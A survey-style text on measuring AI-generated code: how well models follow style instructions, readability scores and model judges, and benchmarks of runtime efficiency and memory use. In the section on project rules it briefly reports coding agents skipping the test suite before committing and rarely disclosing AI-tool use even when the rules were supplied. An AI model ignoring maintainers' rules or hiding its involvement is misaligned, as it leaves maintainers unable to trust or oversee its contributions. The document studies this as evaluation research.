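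Claude 4 Opus followed a single instruction on 88.77% of the everyday tasks. When a prompt contained five instructions, it followed all of them on 46.75% of these tasks, the best result of any model. On the contest problems, the best result with five instructions was GPT-5's 40.95%. When the instructions came one at a time, as edits to existing code, GPT-5 reached 48.51% on the everyday tasks and 50.14% on the contest problems.

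Much of this fall comes from requiring the model to follow every instruction at once. If Claude 4 Opus had an independent 88.77% chance of following each instruction, it would follow all five about 55% of the time. The rest of the fall may come partly from the order of the instructions, since models followed those in the middle of the list less reliably on the everyday tasks. The extra instructions also made the code less correct, lowering pass@1 by about 6% of its original value on average.

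Zhong and colleagues removed instructions that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed more than 90% of the time without a loss of correctness, so these scores don't apply to style rules in general. A benchmark of ordinary PEP 8 rules would give much higher scores.

*CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025) found a similar gap between following most instructions and following all of them. Its 1,000 Python tasks have an average of seven constraints each. GPT-4o satisfied 92.42% of the constraints, but satisfied every constraint on only 65.6% of tasks. The best of the 14 models, o3-mini, scored 96.70% and 84.0% on these two measures, and the weakest scored 69.13% and 17.7%. Most of the 13 categories of constraint cover matters that have little to do with style, such as error handling and security, so CIFE is better evidence about following instructions than about following coding conventions.

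In *SWE-IF* and *CIFE*, researchers and language models chose the instructions. For *CodeAlignBench*, Mehralian, Shar and colleagues (2025) instead recruited 30 developers, showed them pairs of correct programs and asked which they preferred. The developers then wrote instructions that would turn the other program into the one they preferred. After filtering, 228 instructions remained, 32 of them cosmetic, such as adding comments or using consistent names.

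Ten models then received these instructions either with the original task or as a follow-up to existing code. In Python, GPT-5 followed 55% of the cosmetic instructions when they came with the task and 79% when they came as follow-ups. For structural instructions, such as using a list comprehension, the figures were 90% and 96%. The cosmetic scores may be lower because "use concise variable naming" leaves more room for disagreement than "use list comprehensions", so a judge could reject a reasonable attempt.

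*Harness-IF* (2026) extends this kind of test to coding agents, with 60 tasks and a library of 642 rules.

### Requested style and default style

A model can have good default style and still be bad at following style requests. Python code normally uses snake case, and most of the models that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2024 strongly preferred it. When the prompt asked for camel case, most complied less than 30% of the time. A linter set to PEP 8 would have rated the same models' usual names highly. A model could also write untidy code by default but follow any style rule it receives.

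To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to compare the same tasks with and without the rules. Dang and colleagues come close to this. They gave 500 tasks to agents using GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5. In one condition, the prompt linked to the project's documentation and told the agent to consult it. In the other, a local file listed all the rules. With only the link, agents tried to fetch the documentation in 28.9% of runs and obtained some of its text in 12.6%, so this condition mostly shows the agents' default behaviour.

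The table shows the percentage of applicable rules that the agents followed in OpenHands, one of the two agent programs tested. Each percentage is an average over the four models.

| Type of rule | Link only | Rules in a local file |
|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | 84.2 | 85.9 |
| Tests and test style | 71.0 | 74.6 |
| Documentation and docstrings | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| Commit conventions | 63.4 | 90.1 |
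| Rules for AI-assisted contributions | 20.6 | 30.7 |

Supplying the rules barely changed how well agents followed language style rules, probably because the models had already learned common Python style in training. It made a large difference to commit conventions, which are often arbitrary. An agent is unlikely to guess, for example, that the first line of a Django commit message should be in the past tense and end with a full stop. But even with the rules in a local file, agents followed less than a third of those on AI-assisted contributions, such as disclosing which AI tools they had used, so lack of information can't be the only problem.

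Overall, agents with only the link broke 43.1% of the applicable rules, but that figure is a poor measure of coding style because, in runs that solved the task, about half the violations came from how the agent worked, such as failing to run the test suite before committing. The checking programs are also imperfect; two professional developers reviewed 150 of them and accepted 87.2%.

### Do the scores agree with people?

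If linter findings measure quality, people should generally prefer code with fewer of them. Huang and colleagues didn't test this and left the comparison with developers' judgements to future work. They cite an earlier large study of SonarQube, which found that some of the issues it reports had a significant but small effect on faults and changes.

Zhong and colleagues offer indirect evidence by comparing their scores with coding ratings from LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The ratings draw on more than 800,000 votes. A mixture of correctness and instruction following matched them better than either did alone. On everyday tasks, instruction following matched the voters' ranking of the models more closely than correctness did, while the reverse was true on contest problems.

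This comparison is between models rather than individual programs. A stronger model may follow instructions better and also give more helpful answers in other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that voters noticed or cared about style. The comparison also covers only how well models follow a style when asked. The number of linter warnings in the code a model writes by default might correlate with the votes quite differently.

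Other studies suggest that static-analysis results and readability can move in opposite directions. *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026) summarises one in which GPT-4o's refactoring removed code smells (signs of poor structure) but made the code less readable. In another, coding agents' commits intended to improve readability often worsened traditional quality metrics. Kadam found that when models revised their code using an analyser's feedback, issue counts fell, but a language-model judge rated the code lower for every model tested.

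Readability models are meant to predict human ratings directly from features of the code, but the evidence that they work is mixed. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) found that no existing model correlated significantly with human ratings, and that the raters didn't agree consistently with one another. *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024), however, found fairly good agreement among developers with similar professional backgrounds. Both results make sense if readability depends on the reader, in which case a score that fits one team may not fit another.

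In *Back to the Future*, Wang and Barr (2026) used a larger collection of 1,100 rated samples from five public datasets and one of their own. Their model combines 11 features, including the length of the longest line and how well a language model can predict the names in the code. On datasets left out of its training, its scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.638 with human ratings. Spearman correlation compares two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The best earlier method averaged about 0.54, so older methods also provide some information about readability.

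Readability models can still be very wrong about individual samples. One sample calculates the day of the week from a table of month offsets hidden in a text string. All five developers who rated it gave it the lowest possible score, while four established readability models placed it between the 74th and 92nd percentiles. Such code can easily satisfy a linter. Of Wang and Barr's 11 features, only the longest line closely matches a common style rule, so a linter count and a readability score should often disagree.

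*Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) found that AI-written and human code had roughly equal readability scores. The AI-written code had a marginally higher median, and the human code varied less. The models that produce these scores have limited accuracy, so the difference in medians is too small to mean much.

A language model used as a judge can evaluate code based on its meaning, which a linter can't. Such judges are probably most reliable on narrow questions. In *CodeAlignBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether a program had followed an instruction, and agreed with human reviewers in 26 of 30 cases. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be between 70% and 95%. Claude Sonnet 4 was also one of the ten models tested. *CIFE* used GPT-4o-mini as its judge, but the published agreement of 0.84 with human annotators is about the quality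 of the constraints, not the verdicts on the code.

Papers agree less about judges that give a general readability score. *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* supports using them, citing a benchmark with 1.4 million evaluations by ten models. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (2026) discusses a study of seven judging methods, whose authors concluded that judges could replace people in some software engineering tasks, but objects that a high correlation with human scores doesn't prove this is safe.

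Judges can also be inconsistent. In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025), repeating the same evaluation gave a different score in 9.37–14.58% of runs. Kadam warns of a bias towards longer answers, which could reward unnecessary comments and code. Averaging repeated scores reduces the random variation but leaves the bias in place. To detect the bias, an evaluator needs ratings from people who would work with the code.

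### If machines read the code

Coding conventions such as snake case exist largely for human readers, so they might matter less if AI agents did most of the reading and editing. Wang and Barr consider the possibility that source code will become the "new assembly", a low-level form that programmers rarely look at.

Wang and Barr reply that people still have to review what agents write. Agents produce code so quickly that human inspection becomes the bottleneck, which makes readable code more valuable. They also expect laws and regulations to require human audits of deployed software for the foreseeable future.

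Their other argument is that readable code helps agents too, because it tends to be more compact and leaves fewer distractions in the limited text a model can process at once. This is plausible, but their experiments compare scores with human ratings and don't test whether agents work better on readable code. The argument also supports some conventions more than others. A misleading name could confuse an agent as well as a person, but camel case probably makes little difference to an agent, and docstrings make code longer.

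Adherence matters less for layout rules, because a formatter can apply them automatically whoever wrote the code. Zheng and colleagues accept that formatting tools can handle some of their requirements, but still consider these requirements a useful test of whether a model follows instructions. Rules about names, tests and documentation are harder to automate. Maintainers are also still adding rules, and 11 of the 12 projects that Dang and colleagues studied now have written policies on AI-assisted contributions.

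## Runtime efficiency

Runtime efficiency has to be measured on correct programs with stated inputs, because which of two programs is faster can depend on the inputs, as in the pair-sum example.

### Growth and constant factors

Running time depends on how many steps a program takes and how long each step lasts. Programmers use O notation to describe how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. For a list of n numbers, O(n) means the work grows in proportion to n, and O(n²) means it grows with the square of n. Doubling the list roughly doubles the work for `running_set`, which is O(n) on average, and quadruples it for `nested_loops`, which is O(n²). The time per step is a constant factor, which multiplies the total by the same amount whatever the length of the list.

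Suppose one set lookup takes as long as three pair checks. For a list of six numbers, `nested_loops` makes 15 checks, while `running_set` makes six lookups, which take as long as 18 checks, so `nested_loops` is slightly faster. For 10,000 numbers, `nested_loops` takes about 1,670 times as long as `running_set`. A benchmark that tests only short lists would therefore give the wrong ranking for long ones.

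Many correctness tests use small inputs, which can hide inefficient code. *Mercury* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2024) notes that HumanEval's tests for computing Fibonacci numbers go no further than the 12th. The simplest recursive solution recomputes the same values repeatedly, so its work grows exponentially. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports almost no efficiency gap between recursion and a simple loop for the third number, but about a millionfold gap for the 40th.

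A large input may not be enough to test a program's speed. A program that looks for a divisor of a number stops almost immediately on most large numbers, because most have a small divisor, so a good speed test needs a large prime. Quicksort, a common sorting method, is fast on a shuffled list, but some versions take O(n²) time on a list in reverse order.

Yang and colleagues built a tool called WEDGE to find such inputs. It runs a program on two similar inputs, one of which takes longer to process, and a language model writes down conditions that seem to cause the slowness. A search program then looks for more inputs that meet those conditions. On problems with inputs under one kilobyte, WEDGE's tests slowed programs by a factor of five on average compared with the original tests, while three alternative sets of generated tests made almost no difference. But the median slowdown was only 1%,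 so either most programs had no such weakness or WEDGE didn't find it.

### Comparing times with human solutions

The simplest score divides the generated program's time by that of a reference solution:

relative time = generated program's time / reference solution's time

*EFFIBENCH* (Huang, Qing and colleagues, 2024) scores a program's speed by dividing its running time by that of a reference solution, so lower is better. A program that takes 300 milliseconds when the reference takes 100 scores 3. The paper uses 1,000 problems from LeetCode, a website where people practise programming, and takes its reference solutions from the top-rated answers in the site's discussion forum. The average score includes only correct programs.

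Averages of ratios can be misleading. *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which model A's code is half as fast as model B's on 99 tasks and 100 times as fast on one. A's average speedup over B is (99 × 0.5 + 100) / 100, or 1.495, which suggests that A writes faster code. But B's average speedup over A is (99 × 2 + 0.01) / 100, or about 1.98, which suggests the opposite. A geometric mean would avoid the contradiction, giving A a speedup of 0.53 over B and B a speedup of 1.90 over A.

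Mercury, the benchmark by Du and colleagues, has 256 LeetCode tasks with an average of 18.4 human solutions each. Its score, Beyond, places a program between the slowest and the fastest of them:

Beyond = (slowest human time − program's time) / (slowest human time − fastest human time)

Times outside the human range are set to the nearest end of that range, and a program that fails a test scores zero. Beyond is the average score over all programs, so it can't exceed the model's pass rate. In the 2024 results, leading models passed about 65% of the time but scored below 50% on Beyond. The benchmark is still in use, for example in the *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026).

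Du and colleagues' Beyond score measures where a program's runtime falls between the fastest and slowest human solutions. They call it a percentile, but it isn't the share of human solutions that the program beats. Suppose five human solutions take 100, 110, 120, 130 and 1,100 ms. A program that takes 200 ms is faster than only one of the five, yet its Beyond score is (1,100 − 200) / (1,100 − 100), or 90%. A single very slow human solution can therefore raise the score of almost every generated program.

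Relative time and Beyond can also rank the same programs differently. In this example, two models each solve two tasks. The fastest human solution, which is also the reference, takes 100 ms on both. The slowest human solution takes 1,100 ms on the first task and 200 ms on the second.

| Model | Time on task 1 | Time on task 2 | Average relative time (lower is better) | Average Beyond (higher is better) |
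|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 600 ms | 100 ms | 3.5 | 75% |
| Y | 100 ms | 200 ms | 1.5 | 50% |

Y scores better on relative time because it never takes more than twice as long as the reference. X scores better on Beyond because its time on the first task is only halfway to the slowest human's, while Y's time on the second task equals the slowest human's. Relative time is more useful to someone paying for the computing. Beyond adjusts for how much human solutions to a task vary, but it depends heavily on which slow solutions the evaluator happened to collect.

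### Programs that run out of time

Evaluators have to set a time limit for very slow programs, and when they stop a program at the limit, they know only that its true running time is longer. If the limit is 2 seconds and the reference solution takes 1 second, recording a stopped run as 2 seconds makes the program look only twice as slow as the reference, even if it would never have finished.

ENAMEL, a benchmark that Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *How Efficient is LLM-Generated Code?*, built from 142 HumanEval problems, avoids this by giving a stopped run zero. It tests each program on several levels of increasingly large inputs. At each level, the score depends on the program's slowest run:

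level score = (time limit − program's time) / (time limit − reference time), or 0 if the program reaches the limit

Suppose the limit is 2 seconds and the reference takes 0.2, 0.5 and 1 second on three levels. A correct program takes 0.3 seconds on the first level and 1.1 on the second, and exceeds the limit on the third. Its level scores are 1.7/1.8 (about 0.94), 0.9/1.5 (0.60) and 0. With equal weights, its overall score is about 0.51. The levels matter because a test with only the largest inputs would give both this program and a far slower one zero.

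Qiu and colleagues then extend pass@k to speed. Their eff@k is the expected score of the best of k programs, where an incorrect program scores zero. As with pass@k, the evaluator can draw n programs and average the best score over every group of k. Four programs that score 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 form six pairs. The best score is 0.8 in three pairs, 0.5 in two and 0.2 in one, so eff@2 is (3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.5 + 0.2) / 6, or 0.60. Eff@1 is the average of all four scores, 0.375.

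GPT-4 had a pass@1 of 0.831 on ENAMEL but an eff@1 of 0.454, so its correct programs had an average efficiency score of about 0.55 (0.454 / 0.831). The standard was high because a human expert wrote the reference solutions using the best algorithms available. Under ENAMEL's tests, 34 of HumanEval's reference solutions exceeded the time limit.

### Clock time and instruction counts

A program's running time varies from run to run because other programs compete for the processor, and recently used data may or may not still be in the cache, a small, fast memory. When Yang and colleagues ran each program five times, clock time varied by 12% on average and the number of processor instructions by 0.03%. They think most of the variation in time came from reading large input files, so a program that mainly calculates would probably vary less.

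EvalPerf, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, uses instruction counts for this reason. Its Differential Performance Score (DPS) compares a program with solutions written by other models. Liu and colleagues sampled 50 solutions per task from each of 21 open models, kept the correct ones and grouped those with similar instruction counts. The slowest solution in each group represents it. A new program's DPS is the percentage of solutions that belong to groups whose representative it beats.

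| Group | Share of solutions | Cumulative share | Representative's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest | 40% | 40% | 1,000 million |
| Second | 30% | 70% | 500 million |
| Third | 20% | 90% | 200 million |
| Fastest | 10% | 100% | 50 million |

In this made-up example, a program that needs 300 million instructions beats the representatives of the two slowest groups, so its DPS is 70%. A second version of the score ignores group size and gives it two out of four, or 50%. No task can dominate the average, however large the speedup, but programs that need 40 million and 4 million instructions both score 100%.

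GPT-4 Turbo's DPS was between 89.9% and 90.7% on four quite different computers. This is much higher than GPT-4's eff@1 on ENAMEL, partly because EvalPerf averages over only correct programs, and partly because beating most model-written solutions is easier than matching an expert's.

Instruction counts are stable because they leave out much of what makes clock time vary, and some of that matters to users. An instruction that needs data from main memory can take many times longer than one that needs data from the cache, but each counts as one. A program executes few instructions while it waits for a disk or a network, but its user has to wait too. Splitting a calculation across eight processor cores can make it finish much sooner while slightly increasing the total count. The position of code in memory can also affect running time. In *An Attempt to Catch Up with JIT Compilers* (2025), adding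 code that never ran changed the running time of some programs by about 5% in either direction.

These omissions probably matter little for short programs that only calculate. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which instruction counts and running times correlated at 0.96 or higher. For a web server or a parallel program, evaluators need to measure clock time, with enough repeated runs to average out the noise.

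### Can the tests detect faster code?

A speed benchmark's tests should at least show a difference between its own slow and fast solutions. Le, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, checked this for EffiBench, Mercury, ENAMEL and EvalPerf. For each of 1,538 tasks, they ran an ordinary solution and a supposedly faster one 30 times each on the benchmark's tests.

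Only 94 (6.11%) of the faster solutions were faster by a statistically significant margin. The share was highest for EvalPerf (13.56%) and lowest for Mercury (4.3%). With so many comparisons, some false positives are likely, but 92 of the 94 differences were large compared with the noise, so most are probably real.

Le and colleagues read 308 of the pairs that showed no significant difference. In 99 of them, the "faster" version contained no meaningful improvement, and in 15 of those the two programs were identical. One "faster" Mercury solution only reordered its conditions. In the other 209 pairs, the "faster" version had a better algorithm or data structure that could plausibly save time, but the test inputs were too small or too easy to show a difference.

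Many of the failures behind the 6.11% figure may show only that an old model was bad at optimising code. EffiBench supplied 1,000 of the 1,538 tasks, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the supposedly faster solutions for all of them.

Le and colleagues' description of ENAMEL's inputs also doesn't match the benchmark's own paper. They report that the longest list for one task had six numbers, whereas Qiu and colleagues describe tests with several levels of large inputs. Le and colleagues also count 164 tasks in ENAMEL, the number in HumanEval, instead of 142. They may have used the original HumanEval tests, in which case their result is weak evidence about ENAMEL itself.

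Small tests do hide differences in speed, though. Liu and colleagues found that existing test inputs could separate solutions into at least four speed groups on only 25 tasks, compared with 121 for more demanding inputs they generated. When Le and colleagues generated harder tests for 1,345 of the tasks without a detectable difference, about a quarter of the faster solutions proved significantly faster. The rest still didn't, so better tests alone can't make a task useful for measuring speed if it leaves little to optimise.

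### How generated code compares with expert solutions

In the original EffiBench results from 2024, GPT-4's correct programs took 3.12 times as long as the reference solutions on average, and 13.89 times in the worst case. StarCoder2-15B, a much weaker model, seemed more efficient, at 2.59 times on average. This is the bias towards weak models described earlier. It may also explain why a newer version of GPT-3.5 Turbo solved more problems than an older one (49.3% against 42.3%) but had a higher relative time (3.40 against 3.18).

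EffiBench-X, by Qing, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *EFFIBENCH-X*, removes this advantage by giving failed programs zero. It has 623 problems in Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Ruby and Go, mostly from contests held after October 2023. For each language, the reference is the fastest human solution available, or a translation by the model o3-mini if there was none in that language. Every program runs on 100 generated tests, with its own processor core and a limit of 10 seconds per run. The time score for a correct program is:

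time score = reference time / generated program's time, up to a maximum of 1

A program that takes twice as long as the reference scores 50%, and one that takes half as long scores 100%. The highest average among 26 models was 62.21%, for Qwen3-32B. Much of the shortfall comes from programs that didn't work, though Qing and colleagues describe the result as about 62% of human efficiency. The last column divides each model's time score by its pass@1 to give the average for its correct programs alone.

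| Model | Time score | Pass@1 | Time score of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62.21% | 70.41% | 88.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.33% | 72.79% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.82% | 79.43% | 60.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.79% | 56.23% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.53% | 43.61% | 56.2% |

When Qwen3-32B's code worked, it was fairly close in speed to the best human code. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the most problems, but its correct programs were much slower. The harder problems that only Gemini solved may explain some of that gap, but not all of it, because Gemini's pass rate was only nine points higher. Even if its programs for those extra problems had scored zero for efficiency, the rest would have averaged about 68%.

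Efficiency also varies by programming language, with DeepSeek-R1's correct programs averaging 90.2% in Python and 71.4% in Java. Qing and colleagues suggest that models have learned to optimise better in popular scripting languages. Another possible reason is that the Python interpreter takes the same time to start for the generated program and the reference, which would bring the ratio of their run times closer to 1.

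Qing and colleagues also say that poor choice of algorithm was the main reason programs from three models were slow. It was clearly the main cause for GPT-4o, accounting for 37.1% of the inefficiencies, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, redundant computation (29.5%) and poor implementation (29.0%) were slightly more common than poor algorithms (28.0%). All these models are now old, so the results are better evidence about how to measure speed than about what current models can do.

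### Faster than most people, slower than experts

Other studies seem to show that models already write faster code than people. LeetCode reports the share of earlier accepted submissions that a program beats on speed. *A Performance Study of LLM-Generated Code on Leetcode* (Coignion, Quinton and Rouvoy, 2024) found that working solutions from one small model, CodeGen-6B-mono, beat 73% of submissions on average. *Performance Review on LLM for solving leetcode problems* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports 63% for OpenAI's o1-mini.

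These results are consistent with EffiBench's, because most LeetCode users aren't trying to write the fastest possible program. Suppose the fastest solution to a problem takes 100 ms and 73% of accepted submissions take more than 300 ms. A program that takes 300 ms is faster than 73% of submissions but still takes three times as long as the fastest one.

The LeetCode averages also cover only working programs. CodeGen-6B-mono solved a problem on its first try 4.5% of the time, so its 73% average comes from a small set of problems that were probably easy.

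The ranks are also unreliable. Coignion and colleagues submitted the same GitHub Copilot solutions before and after testing the other models, and the average rank fell from 77 to 54, probably because their thousands of submissions had changed the population LeetCode ranks against. LeetCode's running times were also noisier than the researchers' local measurements, and the two sets of times had an average correlation of only 0.28. A difference of ten points between two models' ranks therefore means very little, though the claim that models beat the typical submitter may well be true.

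### Speeding up real projects

Newer benchmarks test whether a coding agent can make an existing project faster without breaking it. GSO has 102 tasks, SWE-Perf 140 and SWE-fficiency 498. Each task is based on a real code change that made the project faster, and that change serves as the reference patch. Evaluators compare the running times of the original code, the reference patch and the agent's patch.

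In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked whether the reference patches save time. They ran all 740 patches three times on each of four Google Cloud machine types, with Intel and AMD processors from different generations. They then counted how many patches were faster than the original code in all twelve runs, and how many of those also met the benchmark's own task-inclusion rule in every run.

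| Benchmark | Tasks | Always faster than the original | Always met the benchmark's rule | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.20% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.04% |

SWE-Perf's timings were the least noisy of the three, but most reference patches made almost no difference to how fast its tests ran, so even a little noise could reverse the result. The tests came from the projects' existing unit tests, which developers had written to check correctness. An agent's SWE-Perf score is therefore weak evidence of its ability to optimise code.

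GSO's result of 39 out of 102 is better than it looks because a patch had to meet the benchmark's rule in all twelve runs. The rule normally requires a speedup of at least 1.2 on every selected test. A patch with an independent 95% chance of meeting it in each run would pass all twelve only 54% of the time. The 91 patches that were always faster are better evidence that GSO's tasks contain real improvements.

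To account for timing noise, *SWE-fficiency* (2025) requires the reference patch to reduce runtime by more than twice the standard deviation of the times measured after the change. Evaluators also give each run its own processor cores. *FormulaCode* (2026) likewise keeps only tasks with a statistically significant speedup.

A reliable speedup on one input may not carry over to others. *SWE-Opt* (2026) criticises SWE-fficiency for using a single workload per task, and GSO for combining results from different inputs into one score, which could hide a slowdown at some input sizes. *SWE-Opt* instead uses several workloads per task and tracks memory use.

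GSO and SWE-fficiency score agents very differently. GSO reports the share of tasks on which the agent's patch is correct and at least as fast as the reference, with no credit for a smaller improvement. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup by the reference patch's speedup, so 1 means equally fast. It then takes the harmonic mean over all N tasks:

score = N / (sum of 1/ratio over all tasks), where any ratio below 0.001 counts as 0.001

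A ratio of 1 adds 1 to the sum, while a ratio of 0.001 adds 1,000. An agent that matched the reference on 497 tasks and had the minimum ratio of 0.001 on one would score 498 / (497 + 1,000), or about 0.33. An agent can get that ratio without making the code slower, because a failed patch counts as no change. If the reference made the code 1,000 times faster, an agent whose patch failed would have a ratio of 0.001.

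The table gives the results for the eight models on both leaderboards as of April 30, 2026. All used the same agent program, OpenHands. The last column is the median ratio on SWE-fficiency.

| Model | GSO | SWE-fficiency score | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.18% | 0.1553 | 1.006 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.45% | 0.1482 | 1.004 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.47% | 0.2250 | 0.986 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.63% | 0.1024 | 0.993 |
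| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.71% | 0.1162 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.80% | 0.1056 | 0.919 |
| GPT-5 | 6.86% | 0.1571 | 0.950 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.92% | 0.0313 | 0.497 |

The best GSO score is now far above the early results of under 5%, and models released since April may well do better. On SWE-fficiency, Claude Opus 4.6 beat the reference patch on 258 of the 498 tasks, even though its score of 0.1553 could be read as about a sixth of the experts' speedup. Chen and colleagues found that the ten worst tasks accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight in each model's score. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task had a third of the weight, and removing it would raise the score from 0.225 to about 0.34.

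GSO and SWE-fficiency rank 9 of the 28 possible pairs of models in opposite order. GPT-5, for example, is seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency. When Chen and colleagues applied GSO's scoring rule to the SWE-fficiency results, the number of reversed pairs fell to six, so the scoring rule explains some of the difference and the tasks the rest. They also raised the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5, which moved Claude Opus 4.6 to first place and GPT-5 down to fifth.

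Heavy penalties make sense if one very slow operation could bring down a whole service. For most other purposes, the median ratio and the share of tasks on which the agent matches the reference are easier to interpret, and evaluators should report both.

Chen and colleagues also took the best patch from ten public submissions for each of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks whose reference patches had met the rules in every run. The best patch matched or beat the reference on 384 tasks and still made the code faster on 65 of the other 66. No single agent did this well, and choosing the best patch requires running and timing all ten. The results still mean that human developers' reference patches are becoming too easy a target in these benchmarks, at least for agents that can make many attempts.

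## Memory use

Evaluators measure memory much less often than speed. Of the ten efficiency benchmarks that Qing and colleagues compare, only four list a memory measure by name. Kadam's review groups running time and memory use under one quality, performance efficiency. But in *TRACE* (2025), a benchmark for translating code between programming languages, models that translated more code correctly tended to write code that ran slower (a correlation of −0.54) but used memory more efficiently (0.57). The pattern also held among the models that passed at least 85% of the time, on the 613 tasks they had in common.

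### Peak memory and the memory integral

Peak memory is the largest amount of memory a program holds at any moment of its run. The memory integral adds up the memory held over the whole run, so it is the area under a graph of memory against time:

memory integral = average memory held × running time

A program that holds 100 MB for 2 seconds has a peak of 100 MB and an integral of 200 megabyte-seconds (MB-s). One that holds 150 MB for 1 second has a higher peak but a lower integral, 150 MB-s.

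The integral depends on running time as well as memory, so it isn't an independent measure of memory. The pair-sum programs are an extreme case. Suppose the Python process already holds 10 MB when either function starts, and that `nested_loops` takes 2 seconds and `running_set` takes 1 millisecond. The set raises the peak from 10 MB to about 10.5 MB, but the integral falls from 20 MB-s to about 0.01 MB-s. Someone who looked only at the integral would think `running_set` used about 1,900 times less memory. Dividing the integral by the running time avoids this problem by giving the average memory held.

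The peak matters most when there is a hard limit, because a phone or a server may stop a program that exceeds it, even briefly. The integral of memory over time better reflects how much a program burdens a shared server, since other programs can't use the memory it holds. But *Correctness isn't Efficiency* (Rajput, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that cloud platforms may charge for the memory a customer has configured instead of the memory the program uses. A program that holds 10 MB for 9 seconds and 500 MB for 1 second has an integral of 590 MB-s, but a customer who has to reserve 500 MB for all 10 seconds pays for 5,000 MB-s.

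Some evaluators instead measure the total memory a program allocates. *Benchmarking the Titans* (2026), which tests generated code for Microsoft's .NET platform, uses the number of bytes allocated per operation, including memory that the program releases immediately. `slice_search`, for example, never holds more than one copy of up to 80 KB, but its copies add up to 49,995,000 entries of 8 bytes each, or about 400 MB. A high total like this mostly slows the program down, because the program keeps requesting and releasing memory.

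### Exchanging memory for time

Programs often save time by storing what they would otherwise have to recompute. The set in `running_set` is one example. A recursive Fibonacci function can store each intermediate result and calculate it only once. A program that often needs the sine of a whole number of degrees can calculate all 360 values at the start and keep them in a lookup table. The stored values take up extra memory for as long as the program might need them.

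A poor program can waste both time and memory, though, and then one change can reduce both. These two functions count the lines in a log file that contain the word "ERROR".

```python
def load_all(path):
    with open(path) as f:
        lines = f.readlines()
    return sum("ERROR" in line for line in lines)

def stream(path):
    with open(path) as f:
        return sum("ERROR" in line for line in f)
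```

For a 2 GB file with 100 characters per line, `load_all` holds about 3 GB in memory, because Python adds some overhead to each of the 20 million lines. `stream` holds one line and a small buffer. It usually finishes sooner too, because it doesn't build a huge list. Streaming works here because the function needs each line only once, whereas a program that sorts the lines can't discard them as it goes.

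In a less obvious example from Rajput and colleagues, the task is to find the largest number in every window of k consecutive numbers. One correct solution first copies every window into a list. For a million numbers and windows of 1,000, that list has about a billion entries and takes up 8 GB. Another solution keeps a queue of the positions that could still hold a maximum. The queue never contains more than 1,000 positions, and each position enters and leaves it at most once, so this solution also needs far fewer operations.

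Models have had trouble writing programs with a required combination of running time and memory use. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) tests whether models can write programs whose time or memory grows at a stated rate, such as O(n). The best scores were 6.5% for time and 5.6% for memory, counting a problem as solved only if the model met every target set for it. Current models may do much better than the leading models in that test, which included DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Qwen3-32B.

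### How evaluators measure memory

A memory profiler usually checks a program's memory use at regular intervals, so it can miss a short spike like the one in `running_set`. Python enlarges a set by copying its contents into a bigger table before releasing the old one. About halfway through 10,000 numbers, the function therefore holds two tables totalling about 655 KB, compared with 524 KB at the end. The spike lasts well under a millisecond, so sampling every 0.1 milliseconds, as Qing and colleagues do, might catch it, but sampling every millisecond probably wouldn't.

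*PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by reading the peak memory use that the operating system records for each process. It measures memory in a separate run so that the measurement doesn't affect the timing.

The result also depends on which memory the evaluator counts. A reading for the whole process includes the interpreter, the libraries and the input. In the pair-sum task, a list of 10,000 integers takes about 360 KB, and every solution needs it. Rajput and colleagues instead use the Python tool tracemalloc to count only the memory that the generated code allocates. This makes it easier to see how the code's design affects memory use, but it doesn't measure how much memory a user needs to run the whole process.

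Memory readings can change between runs of the same program. Python releases most objects as soon as nothing refers to them, but leaves some to a garbage collector, which runs from time to time. The process may also keep freed memory for later use, so the operating system still counts it as in use.

Peak memory use is fairly steady across repeated runs. When Rua and colleagues measured each solution five times, a single reading typically differed from the average by 1% or less in all seven programming languages, though C# and Java had some larger outliers. They also submitted programs to LeetCode five times each, and the highest memory reading was typically 1.05 times the lowest, compared with 1.26 times for running time.

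Coignion and colleagues found that LeetCode's memory readings for the same solutions fell over time, which makes it harder to compare models tested on different days.

### When every program looks the same

The interpreter's fixed memory use can hide large differences between small programs. Suppose Python uses 20 MB before a program does anything, and one solution needs 1 MB for its own data while another needs 4 MB. Their peak memory use is 21 MB and 24 MB, so the ratio is 1.14 instead of 4.

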